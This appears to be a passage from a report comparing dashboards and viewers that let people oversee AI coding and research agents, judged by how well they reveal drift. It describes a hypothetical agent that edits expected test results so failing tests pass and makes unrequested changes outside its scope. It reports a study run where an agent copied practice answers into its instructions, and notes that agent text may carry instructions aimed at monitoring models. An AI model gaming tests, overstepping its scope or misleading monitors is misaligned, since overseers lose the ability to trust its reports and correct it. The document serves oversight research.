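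Inspect also lets users control evaluations while they run. The commands in UK AISI's *Control Channel* show what each attempt is doing and how long it has been idle, and users can pause or cancel it. An attempt waiting for a person's approval has nothing pending in its transcript and could look idle, so the list of attempts shows that it is waiting for approval and for how long. By default, the commands leave out text the agent wrote, because it could contain instructions aimed at a language model monitoring the run. A dashboard that uses a model to summarise agents' work takes that risk at every update.

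Reviewers open and label Inspect Scout's results in Scout View. According to its release notes (Meridian Labs, 2026), Scout View shows approvals within the tool calls they concern and marks context compaction. Scout can import transcripts from LangSmith, Phoenix and Claude Code (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Scout*), so a team can review runs in Scout and keep its existing logging product. In April 2026 the developers fixed a bug that had put an error marker on every model and tool event in the timeline. A bug that removed all the markers would be harder to notice, because failed runs would look successful.

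METR's platform, Hawk, is for teams with many evaluations. Users can compare attempts across evaluations and models, see a timeline of each attempt, and search all the transcripts they have permission to read. METR's *Web Viewer* warns that even a completed text search skips separately stored attachments and parts of some large fields. A search with no matches is therefore weak evidence that no agent did what the user was looking for.

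Hawk's approval screen gives reviewers more context than many permission requests do. It shows the complete command, the agent's preceding message and, if a monitor raised an alert, the monitor's explanation. The reviewer can approve the command, block it and let the agent continue, or end the attempt. Hawk records which account was used to make the decision, but METR notes that Hawk can't determine whether a person or a program was using that account.

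Inspect View and Hawk both depend on what Inspect records. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), releases in October fixed one bug that let agents' commands bypass the transcript and another that changed logged messages when an agent later edited them. The changelog gives no figures for how often either happened. The log is still much better evidence than an agent's own account, but a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent did nothing.

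### Logging products for developers

LangSmith, Langfuse and Phoenix record an application's model and tool calls so developers can inspect them. A long run produces too many calls to show at once, so a display may merge or hide some.

Langfuse can draw a run as a graph, which by default merges all steps with the same name into one node with a counter (Langfuse, *Agent Graphs*). The billing run would shrink to a few nodes, such as "read file", "edit file" and "run tests", with arrows looping between them. The edit to the expected totals at 3:47 would only raise the counter on "edit file". In July, Langfuse (2026) added an expanded mode that gives every call its own node. This mode would show an edit between the failed test and the pass, but a run with 554 tool calls would need at least 554 nodes.

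LangSmith has the most detailed system for tracking human review. LangChain's *Annotation queues* describes a queue that marks each run as needing review, needing someone else's review, or complete. If a team names the reviewers, an item stays open until all of them have submitted feedback. But the status applies to a whole run or conversation, so a reviewer who read only the closing message can mark six hours of work as complete. Teams can also build custom layouts that omit tool calls, which would leave reviewers judging the agent mainly by its own account of what it did.

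LangSmith can also show two runs side by side for reviewers to judge which is better on each criterion. Teams often use this to compare a candidate model with their current one. It works well for that, but an overseer looking for drift needs to compare the beginning and end of a single run. If both models edited the failing tests, a reviewer might rate them equal. Langfuse's *Annotation Queues* describes a similar list, in which reviewers add scores and comments and mark items complete.

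### Session screens of coding agents

Anthropic's *Agent view* describes a screen for people who run several Claude Code sessions at once, with one row per session. Sessions that need an answer or have code ready for review come first, then those that are working, then a single group of those that finished, failed or were stopped. Users can reply to an agent or stop it without opening the full session, and they can get a notification when an agent needs input, finishes or fails.

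None of those states indicates that an agent is working on the wrong thing. A small model writes a one-line summary for each row, and for a working session this summary gives the agent's own description of its work. In hour five, the billing agent's row might read "Making payment retries consistent with billing", which would give the engineer little reason to open it.

Selecting the row opens a panel with the latest output or question, which Anthropic considers enough most of the time. When an engineer opens the whole session, Claude first gives a short recap. The row, panel and recap all draw on the agent's own text, so the engineer has to read the full conversation to check that text against the tool calls. Sub-agents don't get separate rows, so the research run that Pilditch and colleagues studied would have been a single row, although its 79 sub-agents generated 89% of the tokens.

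Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* states that, at launch, each row on the screen also showed when the user had last interacted with the session. The current documentation describes the session's age instead. The time of last interaction was more useful to someone returning from a meeting, because it showed how much of the run they might have missed.

GitHub's *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* (2025) describes a screen that shows the Copilot coding agent's session log next to the changed files. A reviewer can compare the agent's reasons with its edits and send new instructions, which the agent takes up after its current tool call. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* adds that users can see token use and session length, and stop the agent. The log also groups similar tool calls to reduce noise, according to GitHub's *Introducing the Agents tab in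 your repository* (2026), but this could put an edit to a test in the same group as edits to ordinary code.

The list of changed files comes closest to a fixed baseline on these session screens because it shows how the code differs from its starting point. It would include all 15 files outside the billing folder, but the engineer would still have to remember that the instruction had ruled out unnecessary changes.

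### The features side by side

The table compares eight screens, including AgentGUI, the open-source dashboard from Zhao and colleagues. A dash means the feature was not found in the screen's documentation, so the product may still have it.

| Screen | Action log | Links claims to actions | Compares runs | Shows change from a baseline | Marks what a person has read | Allows intervention | Tested on people |
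|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect View | Yes | — | Repeated attempts at a task | — | — | By separate commands | — |
| Scout View | Yes, from several sources | Scanner findings only | — | — | Labels only | — | — |
| Hawk | Yes | — | Across evaluations and models | — | — | Approve, block or end | — |
| LangSmith review queues | Yes, but custom layouts can omit tool calls | — | Two side by side | Between two runs | Whole runs | — | — |
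| Langfuse graphs and queues | Yes, merged by default | — | — | — | Whole runs | — | — |
| Claude Code agent view | In the full session | — | — | — | — | Reply or stop | — |
| GitHub Copilot sessions | Yes, similar calls grouped | Log beside changed files | — | Changed files | — | Redirect or stop | — |
| AgentGUI | Yes | In audits | — | Audit against the task | — | Redirect | Eight people |

Every screen in the table gives access to a log, and most let someone act. The gaps are in the columns that matter most for drift. An overseer who already suspects something can usually find out what an agent did, but gets little help comparing it with the instruction. None of the screens records which passages of a transcript a person has opened. AgentGUI is the only one with a reported user study, though companies may have tested their screens privately.

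Other prototypes have features that the commercial screens lack. Zhao and colleagues describe AgentLens, which helps people analyse long histories of simulations with many agents, and AGDebugger, which lets users edit the messages that agents send each other and reset a team to an earlier point. An engineer could use this to return the billing agent to the moment before it changed the expected totals and add "not even by a cent". The tool should keep the original branch so that the evidence of what went wrong isn't lost. Magentic-UI, the web agent used in the layout experiments described earlier, lets people plan a task with the agent and share the work.

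### AgentGUI's test with eight people

AgentGUI shows agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Opening an agent's desk shows its run in several views: a feed of its text and tool calls, a timeline of how long it spent on each activity, a console for commands and code, a log of individual model calls, and a tab with the files it produced. Zhao and colleagues compared AgentGUI with the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent they used.

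The researchers recorded four runs of 19 to 40 minutes. In two, the agent trained a program to classify medical images. In the other two, it tried to improve a model's written instructions for answering medical questions. For each run, they wrote 14 or 15 questions about the agent's activity, its use of time, its output files, its commands and its errors. Each participant used AgentGUI to answer the questions about one run and the Hermes Dashboard to answer those about a run of the other kind. Half started with AgentGUI.

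| | AgentGUI | Hermes Dashboard | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds | 0.023 |
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% | 0.031 |

Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. The gain in accuracy is partly due to one person who scored 50% with the Hermes Dashboard. The other seven must have averaged about 84% with it, which would narrow the gap. The gain in speed looks more reliable, because people did not appear to give up accuracy to work faster.

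The largest savings were on questions about output files (74 seconds) and about how the agent had spent its time (59 seconds). The p-value for the time questions was 0.008, the smallest this test can give with eight people, so all eight must have answered them faster with AgentGUI. This is probably because AgentGUI draws the time spent on each activity, while users of the Hermes Dashboard had to work it out from message timestamps. Showing the calculated times should make that question much faster to answer, but it may not help with questions the designers didn't expect.

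### Finding a fact and noticing a problem

This experiment mostly measured how well people could find evidence. Someone asked a question such as "Which file did the agent write last?" already knows that the last file matters. Participants also had five minutes to explore each interface, and the quiz included directions to the relevant information, which was a sensible way to keep unfamiliarity from distorting the comparison. An overseer, who starts without a question, has to suspect that something is wrong, decide what evidence would reveal it, find that evidence and recognise what it means.

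Roughly, the chance of catching a problem is

P(catch) = P(look for it) × P(find it, having looked)

Suppose an overseer would think to look for a particular problem 30% of the time. If a better viewer raises the chance of then finding it from 80% to 93%, as the share of correct answers rose in the study, the overseer catches the problem 28% of the time instead of 24%. Doubling the chance that the overseer looks would raise the catch rate to 48%, even with the weaker viewer. Many of the failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment happened because participants had never examined the requirement that the code broke.

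Faster lookups could still help indirectly. In half an hour, a reviewer could answer 20 questions at AgentGUI's average speed and 12 at the other viewer's. Reviewers might use the time saved to ask about something unexpected, or they might equally finish early. The study doesn't show which they would do.

One of the four runs contained a suitable problem for testing this. The agent had to write instructions to help a model answer new questions, but it broke the task's rules by copying the answers to the practice questions into the instructions. The model then got every practice question right but only 42% of the test questions. In the other run of that task, the agent noticed midway that it was doing the same thing and rewrote its work. That model scored 40% on the practice questions and finished with 45% on the test questions.

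The study reports no test in which participants were shown each run and asked whether they would accept the result. In such a test, objecting to the copied answers would count as a hit, and objecting to the honest run as a false alarm. Eight participants would have been far too few for this. Only two saw each run in each interface, so one person's verdict would have changed the hit rate by 50 percentage points.

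### An audit that finds missing files

AgentGUI can also use a language model as a manager, which turns the agent's task into a list of criteria, looks for evidence in the transcript and files, and reports whether each criterion is met. If something is unfinished, the software gives the agent the report and has it continue working.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on an invented patient record of 98 files, from which agents had to produce 15 output files. They ran four sizes of the same model 50 times each.

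| Model size | Completion before the audit | Completion after one audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The audit used less than 1% of all tokens. It helped the 4-billion-parameter model most. The researchers think this model had started below the smaller one because it tended to give full file paths, which its protected workspace rejected, so some of its files never appeared. When the audit reported the missing files, the agent wrote them again. This repair is useful because a person could easily assume that a file exists if the agent tried to save it.

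Part of the improvement may have come from giving the agents a second chance. The experiment had no comparison group in which agents were told to check their work and continue but were given no audit findings, so it is unclear how much the manager's diagnosis contributed.

The researchers call the feature drift prevention, but the score counted only whether the required files existed. An agent could have filled all 15 with wrong figures and received full marks. Drift usually leaves evidence such as extra work or a reinterpreted requirement, rather than missing files. A similar score for the billing run might check that the billing service used the new database and the tests passed, and the agent would have met both criteria.

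The manager could look for drift if it had the original tests for comparison and its criteria included limits, such as "no changes outside the billing folder unless the move requires them". But the automatic audits run only while an agent is idle, so the manager might not see the changes to the payments service until the agent had finished them. The experiment didn't test such limits or the timing of the audits. It also used small, locally run models, and the largest had almost no room to improve.

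### What operations dashboards put first

Many teams first see their agents through a dashboard that combines hundreds or thousands of runs. The default page in Langfuse's *Custom Dashboards* shows the number of runs, model costs, response times, scores and model use. LangChain lists run counts, error rates and token use for LangSmith, and Arize's *Project Dashboards* (2025) lists much the same measures for Phoenix. Grafana Labs' dashboard also shows how often each tool fails. Newer releases of Phoenix show response time, tokens and cost under every row of a run, according to Arize's *Release notes* (2026).

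Microsoft's *Operations Hub*, a dashboard for agents that handle incidents in computer systems, goes further towards measuring results. Its analytics page opens with the estimated engineering time saved, the share of incidents resolved, the median time to contain an incident, and a quality score from one to five. Another page shows how many decisions are waiting for a person.

These figures suit the people who pay for agents or keep them running. They also expose some failures very well. A chart of tool calls would have revealed the model in UK AISI's study that submitted its refusals 60,000 times. But here is how the billing run might look on such a dashboard:

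| Measure | What the dashboard would show | What the overseer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $31 of a $50 budget | Some of it paid for unwanted work in the payments service |
| Errors | Two failed tests, then none | The agent changed the expected results |
| Success rate | One more successful run | The full test suite never ran |
| Time saved | Several hours | The estimate may count the payments rewrite as a saving |

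An agent's misbehavior can even improve some of the measures. For example, editing the tests removed two errors and let the run finish sooner. If a manager rewards teams for a high success rate, nobody has much reason to look for such edits.

Averages also hide rare problems. Suppose 990 of 1,000 runs have a quality score of 4.6 and ten bad runs score 1. The average falls to 4.56, which would look the same as 4.6 in a row of stars, and the median stays at 4.6. Even the small drop in the average depends on the software recognising the ten bad runs and scoring them low.

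Microsoft's dashboard also compares the number of runs with the previous period. That is reasonable for workload, but the same comparison would hide a slow rise in out-of-scope edits, because the baseline would rise with them.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP05 Create workflow-specific dashboards for operational health* recommends tailoring dashboards to each job, because general infrastructure dashboards can hide the measures that matter. It also suggests marking software changes on the charts so that operators can see whether a new version caused a shift. Most of its examples concern operations, such as how long each step takes and where requests pile up. A dashboard for human oversight would also need to show the job's limits.

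LangSmith's documentation includes a chart that tracks over time how often an email assistant chooses to reply to a message, notify the user or do nothing. If "do nothing" rose from 20% to 50% without a change in the incoming mail, someone should find out why. The chart is useful because its designer knew which decision to watch. It covers many runs, so it wouldn't show an agent drifting within a single run.

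Teams can add such measures without replacing their logging product. Langfuse, for example, can chart scores that a team attaches to its runs. A separate check could count the files changed outside the agreed scope and the expected results edited after a failed test, then save both counts as scores. The dashboard should list the runs that exceed a limit, since an average over a thousand runs would hide the billing agent's two edited totals.
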